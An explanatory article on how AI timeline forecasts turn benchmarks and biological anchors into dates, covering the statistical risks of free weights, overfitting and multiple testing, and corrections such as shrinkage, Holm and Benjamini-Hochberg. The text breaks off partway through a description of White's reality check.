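# Overfitting and multiple testing in AI timeline forecasts that combine benchmarks or biological anchors

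## How does a set of benchmarks or anchors become a date?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Forecasters usually express it as a probability for each year, or as a median year with a range around it. Nobody can directly measure how far away such an event is, so forecasters use indirect measures. Some use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI models. Others use biological anchors, which are estimates of how much computation it would take to train a very powerful AI, based on a biological quantity such as the brain's processing rate.

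Every benchmark or anchor is a stand-in with obvious gaps, so many forecasts combine several, using weights that somebody has to choose. Combining them sometimes makes a forecast more reliable. But a date that appears to rest on six lines of evidence may depend mostly on how much one person trusted each one, and on versions of the calculation that nobody else saw.

### From a level to a year

Nearly all of these forecasts share one piece of arithmetic:

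years to arrival = (threshold − present level) / growth per year

Where the yardstick grows exponentially, as most of them do, the level is its logarithm, so that steady growth becomes a straight line.

The best-known benchmark extrapolation comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then computed each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a stated success rate (here 50%). The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues set their threshold at one month of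 work, or 167 hours. Reaching it from 110 minutes takes log₂(10,020/110) ≈ 6.5 doublings, and 6.5 × 207 days is about 3.7 years, which gives a date near the end of 2028. Their central estimate is mid-2029, probably because they extrapolated from the long-run trend line and o3 was above it. A forecaster therefore has to choose whether to start from the latest model's horizon or from the trend line.

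The one-month threshold also rests on judgment rather than measurement. Kwa and colleagues gave two sensible reasons for it. The first is an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that an AI that outdid most professionals on month-long tasks would necessarily surpass people at things like writing large applications and founding companies. The second is that a new employee takes roughly a month to start being useful.

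A single year also doesn't show how uncertain each term is, so forecasters replace the numbers with probability distributions. A computer draws one value for each term, works out the year, and repeats this many times; the resulting spread of years is the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, did this for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and gave the doubling time a median of 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9. Lifland's median for the threshold was ten years of human work, about 80 times Jurkovic's median of six weeks. Both still got a median date of 2027, presumably in part because both gave a 40 to 45% chance that each doubling would come faster than the one before, which would shorten the time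 to a distant threshold.

Forecasts based on biological anchors apply the same formula to computation. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shared the standard example in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), where she warned that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux". She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution's. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described this as economic growth ten times faster, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. The threshold is the computation needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, and the present level is the computation a developer can afford. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, estimated that a training run at the demanding end of the range would cost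 around a million trillion dollars as of 2021. The forecast date is the year when a developer's rising budget first covers the falling cost of the training run.

According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, Cotra assumed three sources of growth: algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and spending doubles every two years after 2025. Together they give about 1.3 doublings a year, or a factor of ten roughly every two and a half years, until prices and budgets reach their assumed limits. Forecasters often multiply training computation by the gains from better algorithms and call the result effective compute.

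Forecasters turn to biology because computing alone gives no measure of how much computation would be enough. Cotra's central figure for the brain was 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ operations over thirty years of growing up. She adjusted that total upwards, partly because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and arrived at a median near 10²⁸. Counting the nervous activity of all animals since the first neurons gives about 10⁴¹. The estimates of 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ are the lowest and highest of six anchors, and at the growth rate above, it would take over thirty years to cover the thirteen orders of magnitude between them.

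Cotra told Filan that it was hard to extrapolate AI capabilities directly because people could not agree on what the vertical axis should measure. Someone who measures the share of jobs that machines have taken over gets 0.1% and expects to wait a thousand years, while someone who counts abilities such as vision, hearing and language expects to wait two years. She thought biology gave an axis that was at least a little more measurable. Time horizons and capability indices are later attempts to define the axis using AI performance itself.

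### Index and mixture

There are two quite different things a forecaster can mean by "combining" yardsticks. The first is to merge the scores and extrapolate once. A composite index is one number per model, computed from its scores on several benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

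score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a slope that belongs to the benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. Chess ratings work on a similar idea, since a puzzle can have a rating just as a player can. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the whole table of scores, so the result is an average only in a loose sense. Epoch AI maintains a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

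The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, and extending that trend in a straight line from GPT-5's 2.65 gives around 4.4 by October 2028. That gives an arrival date only once someone decides which score counts as the event. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that the time horizon measures ability in an outside unit, human working time, while an index gives up that unit to include many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues convert their scores to working time by fitting a line between the scores and METR's horizons. By that conversion, a score of 4.4 corresponds to tasks that take people about 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

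In a mixture the forecaster leaves the yardsticks separate, carries each hypothesis all the way to its own distribution over dates, and adds the distributions at the end:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t), with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that the event has happened by year t if hypothesis i is true, and the mixture weight wᵢ is the probability given to that hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis implies an 80% chance of arrival by 2040 and another implies 10%. Equal weights give a forecast of 45%. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 raises it by 14 points to 59%, without any new evidence about either hypothesis.

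Cotra combined her anchors in a weighted mixture, with some weight reserved for the possibility that all of them are too low. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still uses this method. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) combines three separate forecasts, based on how much AI speeds up programmers, on revenue and on time horizon. The forecast based on programmer speedup gets the most weight, partly because its threshold is clearer.

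The difference matters most when the hypotheses disagree. If one points to 2030 and the other to 2070, averaging the two years gives 2050, which neither supports, whereas a mixture keeps both peaks. A discussion under the forum post *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* raises another rule, precision weighting, which weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. This leaves no weights to choose once the variances are known, and it is the right way to combine readings from two thermometers in one room, but it works poorly for rival hypotheses. Applied to anchors at 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ with equal uncertainty, it would produce a narrow peak between 10³⁴ and 10³⁵, even if neither anchor gives that region much probability.

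### Where the choices enter

A specification is one full set of analysis choices. The same five choices recur in both families of forecast.

| Choice | Benchmark extrapolation | Biological anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Yardsticks | Which benchmarks or tasks | Which biological quantities |
| Weights | How much each benchmark or measured trend counts | The mixture weight of each anchor |
| Curve | Steady doubling, or doublings that speed up or slow down | How algorithms, prices and budgets improve, and where they stop |
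| Time window | The trend since 2019, or since 2024 | Which past years set the rates of improvement |
| Threshold | A horizon of a month, or of ten years | How large a model, compared with the brain |

With only three defensible options in each row there are 3⁵ = 243 specifications.

Researchers use a curve twice in time-horizon work, because they also need one to turn raw successes and failures into a horizon. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's later data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. They interpret this to mean that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

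A free weight is one that the forecaster can set by fitting or by judgement, because nothing outside the forecast fixes it. A consumer price index also combines many series, but its weights are not free because household spending determines them. Forecasters sometimes use free weights without calling them weights. Lifland and Jurkovic, for example, settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months by "weighing up" measured values of about 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months, which came from different periods and task sets. Cotra told Filan that assigning weights to her anchors was "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise".

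This freedom creates familiar statistical problems, including overfitting, which means matching the accidents of past data so closely that predictions of new data get worse. For example, a commuter who records bus times for five days can write a rule that gives a different time for each weekday and matches all five exactly. The next week, that rule will probably do worse than "about five minutes late". Having more parameters, or adjustable numbers, makes overfitting easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) compares a model with 8 parameters to the AI Futures Project's model with 33, and lists being "prone to overfitting" among the risks of complexity.

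Multiple testing means trying many hypotheses or analyses, which raises the chance that at least one looks good by luck. If someone reads twenty independent horoscopes, each with a one-in-twenty chance of fitting the day by accident, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Forking paths are harder to notice because the extra analyses are never run. They are the analyses a researcher would have run if the data had looked different, and they still count as tries. For example, a parent who wants a new bedtime to work sees the child sleep longer and reports the hours. If the hours hadn't improved, the parent would have counted wakings or mentioned a better mood at breakfast. The parent acted honestly and made only one comparison, but still had several chances to find an improvement.

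The natural defence is a backtest, which checks a forecasting method against past data that the forecaster withheld when fitting it. For example, someone predicting their heating bill can set aside last winter's bill, fit a rule to the earlier winters, and then compare the rule's prediction with the bill they set aside.

### No past arrival to learn from

Forecasters who combine anchors have no past outcomes to help them set the weights, because transformative AI has not yet arrived. A weather service that combines three models, by contrast, learns every morning which did best, and after a few hundred mornings those results constrain its weights. AI forecasters can still backtest parts of the formula. Kwa and colleagues, for example, found that the trend from 2023 to 2025, without their shortest tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. This is evidence about growth, but it doesn't show whether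 a one-month horizon on software tasks would be transformative or how much to trust one anchor over another.

The fact that transformative AI has not yet arrived is some evidence about when it will. Cotra used it to lower the probability of the cheapest scenarios, reasoning that if a million dollars could buy a transformative model, somebody would very likely have bought one already. This reduces the probability of the earliest dates but does little to show how to divide the rest among later ones. Later assessments of the report also have no actual arrival date to check it against. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the report's headline date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", but the range it offers for comparison, from the late 2020s to the 2040s, is taken from current discussion and is also made up of forecasts.

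Forecasters use judgement to fill the gap between benchmarks or anchors and a date. They get it by elicitation, which means asking a person for a numerical estimate, as when a client asks a builder how many weeks a kitchen will take. Asking that builder or another one again once the old walls are open is re-elicitation. Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer in December 2025 that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they thought unavoidable given how little evidence there is. When they allowed for everything outside their models, their medians for the superhuman coder were 2030 and 2028, and the aggregate forecast from three professional forecasters they consulted was 2033. Such estimates can change quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about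 three months.

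## Why do free weights overfit when there are few models and many benchmarks?

Forecasters who combine benchmarks have an advantage over those who combine biological anchors because they have some past outcomes to fit. They look for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best fits an outcome such as each model's time horizon, revenue or release date. But only a dozen or so models reach the frontier in any short period, while there are dozens of benchmarks. With enough benchmarks, some weighted sum will closely fit almost any outcome across a dozen models.

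### How much fit comes from chance

The usual measure of fit is R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that the weighted sum reproduces. Suppose a forecaster uses linear regression, which sets the weights so that the squared misses add up to as little as possible, and suppose that none of the benchmarks has anything to do with the outcome. R-squared ought to be zero. Its expected value is in fact

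expected R² = K / (N − 1)

where K is the number of benchmarks and N the number of models. JoramSoch (2025), in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, proves this for regressions with an intercept (a constant added to the weighted sum) and normally distributed noise. Five random benchmarks and twelve frontier models therefore give 5/11, or 45%, by chance.

The formula holds because twelve outcomes can vary around their average in only eleven independent directions. Their deviations must add up to zero, so the first eleven determine the last. On average, pure noise is spread evenly over those eleven directions. Each extra benchmark, however irrelevant, lets the regression match one more direction, so five random benchmarks match five elevenths of the noise and eleven match all of it.

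The 45% is also only an average. The formula in *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis* (2025) gives a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Five useless benchmarks will reach an R-squared of 70% or more about one time in eight.

If the random benchmark scores also follow a normal distribution, the fitted sum's average squared error on a thirteenth model is twice what the forecaster would get by ignoring the benchmarks and guessing the average of the first twelve.

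A standard correction, adjusted R-squared, is 1 − (1 − R²)(N − 1)/(N − K − 1), which turns the 45% into exactly zero. But it accounts only for the weights that the forecaster fitted. Someone who picks the best five benchmarks from a pool of 38 has 501,942 possible sets, and needs a further correction for the number of specifications tried.

Composite indices aren't all exposed to this problem in the same way. Ho and colleagues fitted theirs to a whole table of scores, with no outside outcome to match, so K/(N − 1) doesn't apply to it directly. The way to judge their index is to test it on scores withheld from the fit.

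### Two forecasts and one weight

It is easiest to see why fitted weights are so unstable with only two forecasts. Suppose neither is biased. Their errors e₁ and e₂ have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and a correlation of r. If the first forecast gets a weight of w and the second gets 1 − w, the combined error is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂, and its variance (here, the average squared error) is

V(w) = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)rs₁s₂

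This is a U-shaped curve, and the best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero:

2ws₁² − 2(1 − w)s₂² + 2(1 − 2w)rs₁s₂ = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives

w = (s₂² − rs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

This result goes back to Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*. It is correct as long as somebody knows s₁, s₂ and r. The difficulty is how strongly the answer depends on them when the two forecasts tend to make the same mistakes, as forecasts from similar benchmarks probably will. With s₁ fixed at 1, the best weight on the first forecast is:

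| s₂ | Weight if r = 0 | Weight if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

With uncorrelated errors, changing s₂ from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the first forecast's weight only slightly. With a correlation of 0.9, the same change raises that weight from 0 to almost 1. At s₂ = 1.2 it is 1.29, so the second forecast gets a weight of −0.29, which means the forecaster subtracts it. According to Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) in *The forecast combination puzzle*, both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if r is smaller than the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger.

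A dozen past errors are far too few to detect a 10% difference in s₂. If the two forecasts are equally good and r is 0.9, the true weight is 0.5, but an estimate of it from twelve past errors has a standard error of about 0.7.

Getting the weight right also helps only a little. If s₂ is 1.1, moving from equal weights to the best weight lowers the variance from about 1.05 to 1.00, which makes the typical error about 2% smaller. Misjudging s₂ can increase the error by more. If a forecaster believes s₂ is 1.1 and uses a weight of 0.96, but s₂ is really 0.9, the variance is 0.98, when equal weights would have given 0.86.

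### Series that rise together

Nearly all capability scores rise with time, so a bad choice of weights is hard to notice. Suppose two benchmark series are both 60 points below the threshold today, and one has been growing by 10 points a year and the other by 20. Extrapolating the slow series alone puts the event six years away, and extrapolating the fast one alone puts it three years away. An index with weight w on the fast series and 1 − w on the slow one grows by 10 + 10w points a year, so equal weights put the event 60/15 = 4 years away.

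Suppose the forecaster tries to choose w by comparing the index with an outside measure, such as a panel's ratings of the best available model, which have risen by about 15 points a year. If they judge the match by correlation, the data can't help, because any two rising straight lines are perfectly correlated and so every value of w gives the same R-squared. With a rating every six months for two years and a random scatter of 5 points in each, that R-squared would be around 90%. The forecaster could truthfully report it in support of either the three-year forecast or the six-year one.

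Comparing the two in points per year does use the growth rates, but five noisy ratings give only a rough estimate of a growth rate. The standard error is about 3 points a year, so the range within two standard errors of 15 is about 9 to 21. That range is consistent with every weight from 0 to 1 and every date from three to six years away.

The earlier figure of 45% also understates overfitting when series share a trend, because it is based on the assumption that useless benchmarks look like noise. A useless but rising series, such as cinema ticket prices, will match a rising outcome far better than noise would. Forecasters can guard against this by comparing changes from one release to the next instead of levels. The signals are then much weaker, but any remaining correlation is more informative.

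### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists met this problem decades ago. The first example dates from 1963, when, according to Clements (2017), Barnard took the plain average of two forecasts of monthly airline passenger miles. One came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, and the other from a Box-Jenkins model, a more elaborate way of predicting a series from its own past. Granger (2001) recalled that the plain average did better than either forecast, and that the obvious next step was to ask whether a weighted average would do better still.

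Bates and Granger used each forecast's past errors to set its weight, and their main conclusion was that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either forecast alone. Doing better than the plain average of the forecasts is harder, and in later work fitted weights have often failed to do so.

Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, forecast economic growth in seven countries from quarterly data for 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a simple model that used only past growth. Combinations of these forecasts often did better than that model. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, were those whose weights depended least on the predictors' recent performance. Stock and Watson coined the term "forecast combination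 puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple combinations outperform sophisticated ones. This is a puzzle because equal weights are one of the possible choices, so the best weights can't do worse than equal weights.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the problem to the difference between the best weights and estimates of them. A small simulation and a reanalysis of a 2003 study by Stock and Watson both supported the view that error in estimating the weights from a limited sample cancels out any gain the weights could have brought. Both also supported the common advice to ignore correlations between forecasts when estimating weights, and to base each weight only on the size of that forecast's past errors. In the reanalysed study, though, the advantage of the plain average was too small to matter in practice. Their case is therefore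 mostly that fitted weights are rarely worth the trouble, and only sometimes that they do real harm.

Claeskens and colleagues put the same explanation into algebra. Once the forecaster estimates the weight, the weight is itself random. In the simplest case, where the estimate is independent of the forecasts being combined, the variance of the combination is V(w) at the average weight plus an extra term:

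var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the two forecasts. A fixed weight of one half has no such term. If the estimated weights and the forecasts depend on each other, as they usually do when both come from the same data, the combination can also be biased even though neither forecast is.

They then measured the effect by simulating a series in which each value depended on the previous two values plus a random shock. One forecast used the latest value and the other used the value before it. They estimated the weight from thirty observations, combined the forecasts and recorded the error, repeating this a million times for each setting. When the two forecasts were equally good, so that the right weight was one half, the full formula produced an error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights did. It did up to about 15% better than equal weights when one forecast was much better than the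 other.

Claeskens and colleagues describe the estimated weights as generally better in the second set of simulations, but their results support this only for the version that ignores correlation. That version did better than equal weights at ten of the thirteen settings and was never more than half a percent worse. The full formula, which includes correlation, did worse at seven of the thirteen.

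Their 3–4% penalty agrees with a general rule. If errors are normally distributed and their behaviour doesn't change over time, estimating the weights of K forecasts from N past outcomes raises the variance above that of the best combination by an average of

(K − 1) / (N − K)

Their thirty observations yielded 28 usable errors, so for two forecasts the rule gives a penalty of 1/26, or 3.8%. For five forecasts and twelve outcomes it gives 4/7, or 57%, and it takes a hundred outcomes to bring the penalty for five forecasts down to about 4%. Free weights are dangerous when models are few and benchmarks are many mainly because the penalty grows with every benchmark added, and very steeply once the number of forecasts (K) gets close to the number of outcomes (N).

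Some statisticians dispute this account. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, blame the usual procedure, in which a forecaster first fits each model and then fits the weights. They show that tests comparing combinations built this way can have little power to detect a real difference, so the plain average looks as good as anything else. They recommend more efficient estimation where feasible. *The Simulacrum* (2026) reports a similar attempt, in which a neural network that learns to combine two forecasting methods directly beat their equal-weight average in only about 49–59% of cases, depending on the dataset. Even if Frazier and colleagues are right about long economic series, a forecaster with twelve models has too little data for better estimation to make five free weights reliable.

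### Equal weights in psychology

Psychologists reached a similar conclusion independently. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, described an attempt to predict how the faculty at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students. The predictors were an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of the student's previous college. Weights fitted on half of the students and tested on new ones gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings. Putting the three predictors on a common scale and weighting them equally raised the correlation to 0.48. The admissions committee's judgements correlated 0.19 with the ratings, although that comparison could include only 23 students.

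Dawes thought that people are good at choosing which information to consider but bad at combining it. He cited a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity were almost useless for predicting how long a patient would survive, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival. This suggests that AI forecasts should rely on experts to choose the benchmarks, but rely less on their judgment of how much weight each should get.

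He also gave a rule of thumb that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per predictor before they do better than equal weights on new data. By that rule, five benchmarks would need 75 to 100 models, while twelve models supply only 2.4 observations per benchmark.

Dawes recommended equal weights for cases where nobody can measure the outcome, and forecasters of transformative AI are in that position. His example was choosing students for their long-term professional "self-actualization", which nobody could assess for at least twenty years. However, his evidence concerns correlation, which depends on getting people in roughly the right order. A timeline also needs the right growth rate. As the two rising series above show, a combination can have an excellent correlation and still be wrong by years, so equal weights can give a wrong forecast even though they prevent overfitting.

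Even with equal weights, the forecaster has to choose which series to include and what units to use. If the forecaster adds a third series to the earlier example, and it is another coding benchmark that grows by 20 points a year like the fast one, the fast trend gets two thirds of the weight. The equal-weight index then grows by 16.7 points a year, and the wait falls from 4 years to 3.6.

### When fitted weights do better

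Equal weights are exactly right under some conditions. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, describes one in which all the forecasts have errors of the same size and every pair of errors has the same correlation. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends the idea to weighted mixtures of whole probability distributions, which is how Cotra combined her anchors. One of its conditions is that all the distributions perform equally well on average, which the paper calls a plausible default when there is little to tell them apart. Real forecasts never meet these conditions exactly, but the closer they come, the less there is to gain from fitting the weights.

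Fitted weights do better when the forecasts differ a lot in quality and there are many past outcomes to show it. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) studies forecasts of when an event will happen, so it is closer to AI timelines than most of this literature. Equal weights did worse than most of the other combination methods in both a simulation and a case study. But meteorologists, unlike AI forecasters, have a long record of past events from which to learn the weights.

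Free weights also rely on the relationships in the data staying the same. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reviews work showing that when every model is somewhat wrong and the process being forecast changes partway through, weights meant to be optimal may do worse than a plain average. AI progress may well be such a process, since the three doubling times that Lifland and Jurkovic considered were far apart. They chose 4.5 months, which is close to the plain average of 4.3.

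Consistent with most of this evidence, Armstrong (2020) recommends in *Combining Forecasts* starting from equal weights and changing them only with good domain knowledge or information about which method should be most accurate. In AI forecasting, a good reason to change a benchmark's weight might be that its answer keys are faulty. A much weaker reason is that the combined index fits last year's models slightly better when one benchmark has a weight of 0.6.

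### Shrinking towards equal weights

Forecasters don't have to choose between equal and fitted weights. Shrinkage means moving each fitted weight part of the way back towards the equal one:

shrunk weight = λ × (1/K) + (1 − λ) × fitted weight

where λ runs from 0, which keeps the fitted weight, to 1, which gives equal weights. For two forecasts, the best value is

λ = v / (v + d²)

where v is the variance of the fitted weight and d is the distance between the truly best weight and one half. A noisy estimate calls for more shrinkage, and a large real difference between the forecasts calls for less. With no past outcomes at all, v is unlimited and λ is 1.

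The earlier example shows what this is worth. With s₁ = 1, s₂ = 1.1 and r = 0.9, each method has this much more error variance than the best possible combination:

| Past outcomes | Equal weights | Fitted weights | Shrunk weights | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.8% | 10.0% | 3.2% | 0.68 |
| 30 | 4.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 0.43 |
| 100 | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.18 |

Fitted weights start to outperform equal weights at about 23 outcomes. The choice of weights can affect a forecast date more than these percentages suggest. If a forecaster fitted a weight of 0.96 to the faster of the two rising series, the threshold would be 3.1 years away. Shrinking that weight toward 0.5 with a λ of 0.68 lowers it to 0.65 and moves the date to 3.6 years away, compared with 4 years at equal weights.

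A cruder kind of shrinkage is to forbid extreme weights. In *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone combined professional forecasts of euro-area growth and inflation. They found that fitting the weights was viable even with many forecasters, provided that no weight was negative and the weights added up to one. In the two-forecast example, this rule would change the weight of 1.29 to 1. It prevents a forecaster from subtracting one benchmark from another, but it still allows a single benchmark to get all the weight.

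The shrunk column in the table shows a best case because it uses the best λ, which depends on d, and anyone who knew d would already know the right weight. A forecaster has to estimate λ by withholding some models from the fit, which is hard with only twelve models, or choose it by judgement. If they choose it after seeing which date each value produces, λ becomes another free parameter.

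## Which multiple-testing correction fits which kind of search?

A forecaster who chooses a shrinkage value, a set of benchmarks or a starting year after seeing the results is running a search, and a long enough search will usually find something that looks good. Multiple-testing corrections raise the standard of evidence to match the size of the search. The best-known ones are meant for separate tests, and only a few suit a forecaster who has tried many versions of one calculation.

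### What twenty tries cost

Most corrections start from a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is nothing to find. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%, so a test of a useless benchmark gives a false success one time in twenty. Twenty independent tests of this kind have a 64% chance of at least one false success, the same as in the example of the twenty horoscopes.

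That 64% is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false success anywhere in the list. The false discovery rate is the average share of false successes among the results that a researcher declares significant. If a researcher declares 100 results significant and 5 are false, they have made a family-wise error, but only 5% of those results are wrong.

### Three corrections on one list

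Suppose a forecaster tests separately whether each of six benchmarks helps predict AI companies' revenue. The table lists the p-values from smallest to largest, with the limit each correction sets.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
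| 4 | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, five benchmarks pass. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, six, and uses the result, 0.0083, as the threshold for each test, so only the first benchmark passes. This works because the chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the chances for each test, which here is 6 × 0.0083, or 5%.

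Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The first two benchmarks pass and the third fails. The family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%. If four of the six benchmarks are useless, at most two others can pass before the first useless one is tested, so its p-value is compared with a threshold of at most 0.05/4. The chance that any of the four has a p-value below 0.05/4 is at most 5%. Holm's method never passes fewer results than Bonferroni, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity.

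The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate and starts from the largest p-value. The limit for the kth smallest p-value is k × 0.05/6. The largest p-value within its limit is 0.031, so the forecaster accepts that benchmark and every benchmark with a smaller p-value. Four benchmarks pass, including the third, although its p-value of 0.026 is above its own limit of 0.025. The reasoning is that six useless benchmarks tested at the fourth limit, 0.0333, would give 0.2 false successes on average, which is 5% of the four accepted. The method keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% if the tests are independent, and also under some kinds of positive correlation.

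The corrections differ in the same way on real data. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, analysed a programme for premature babies at eight sites. Its effects were statistically significant at seven sites with ordinary tests, six with Benjamini-Hochberg and five with Bonferroni. They describe Bonferroni as implicitly assuming independent tests, but its limit on the chance of any false positive holds however the tests are related.

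Researchers who compare language models have started to use these corrections. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared the answers of six small open models to the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Five of the fifteen pairs of models differed significantly before correction, and three did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three was not significant under another defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033.

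In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) did the same for the published scores of nine models on MMLU, an older benchmark of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after Holm's correction. The sizes of those three gaps imply uncorrected p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so all eight gaps would have been significant without the correction. Chandrahas corrected for all 36 possible pairs, not just the eight neighbouring ones, because comparisons a researcher makes but doesn't report still count.

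### Why these rules fit timelines badly

Two specifications that differ only in whether the trend starts in 2023 or 2024 use nearly the same data, so they will usually succeed or fail together. If twenty one-sided tests at the 5% level have pairwise correlations of 0.9, the chance of at least one false success is about 14%, compared with 64% if the tests were independent. Bonferroni lowers the 14% to about 1%, which is much stricter than the forecaster intended and makes real effects easy to miss. For the 501,942 ways of picking five benchmarks from 38, Bonferroni would require a p-value below one in ten million.

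All three rules also require the number of tests, which published timelines seldom report. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues likewise complain in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that financial analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried, so investors can't judge how overfitted a backtest is.

A perfect log wouldn't solve this, because of forking paths. In *The garden of forking paths*, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named the problem and argued that multiple comparisons can mislead even without a "fishing expedition" and even when the researcher chose the hypothesis in advance. A p-value is a probability over all the data that might have come up, so it is too small if different data would have led the researcher to a different test.

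In 2007 Satoshi Kanazawa reported that very attractive people have more daughters. In an American survey, 52% of their babies were girls, against 44% for everyone else, with a p-value of 0.015. The survey rated attractiveness on a five-point scale in three waves of interviews. Kanazawa compared the top category with the other four, but he could have drawn the line elsewhere or used other waves. Gelman and colleagues counted 20 possible comparisons, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0025. Kanazawa's result fails that test even if he ran only one comparison. A forecaster who drops a model from a trend because its score looks odd has much the same problem, because he too could have made other choices.

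Most forecasts end in a date, such as a median of 2032. A date is not a hypothesis test, so it has no p-value and no 5% threshold to divide by the number of tries. A search can still push the date earlier or later, and the simplest remedy is to publish the dates that the other specifications give. P-values do apply to some of the claims behind the date, such as that one index predicts better than a simpler method, or that growth sped up in a particular year.

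### Testing the best of many forecasts

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares the problem to a newsletter scam. A swindler tells half of a mailing list that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each week after that, the swindler repeats the split among only the readers who received the correct forecast. After ten weeks, about one in every thousand of the original readers has seen ten correct forecasts and may be willing to pay for the next.

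White's null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that even the best candidate predicts no better than a baseline, such as "growth will stay at its past average". His procedure, called the reality check, has five steps:

1. For every candidate k and every past forecast, subtract the candidate's squared error from the baseline's. The average of these differences, f̄ₖ, is positive if the candidate did better.
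2. Find the best result, V = maxₖ √n f̄ₖ, where n is the number of past forecasts.
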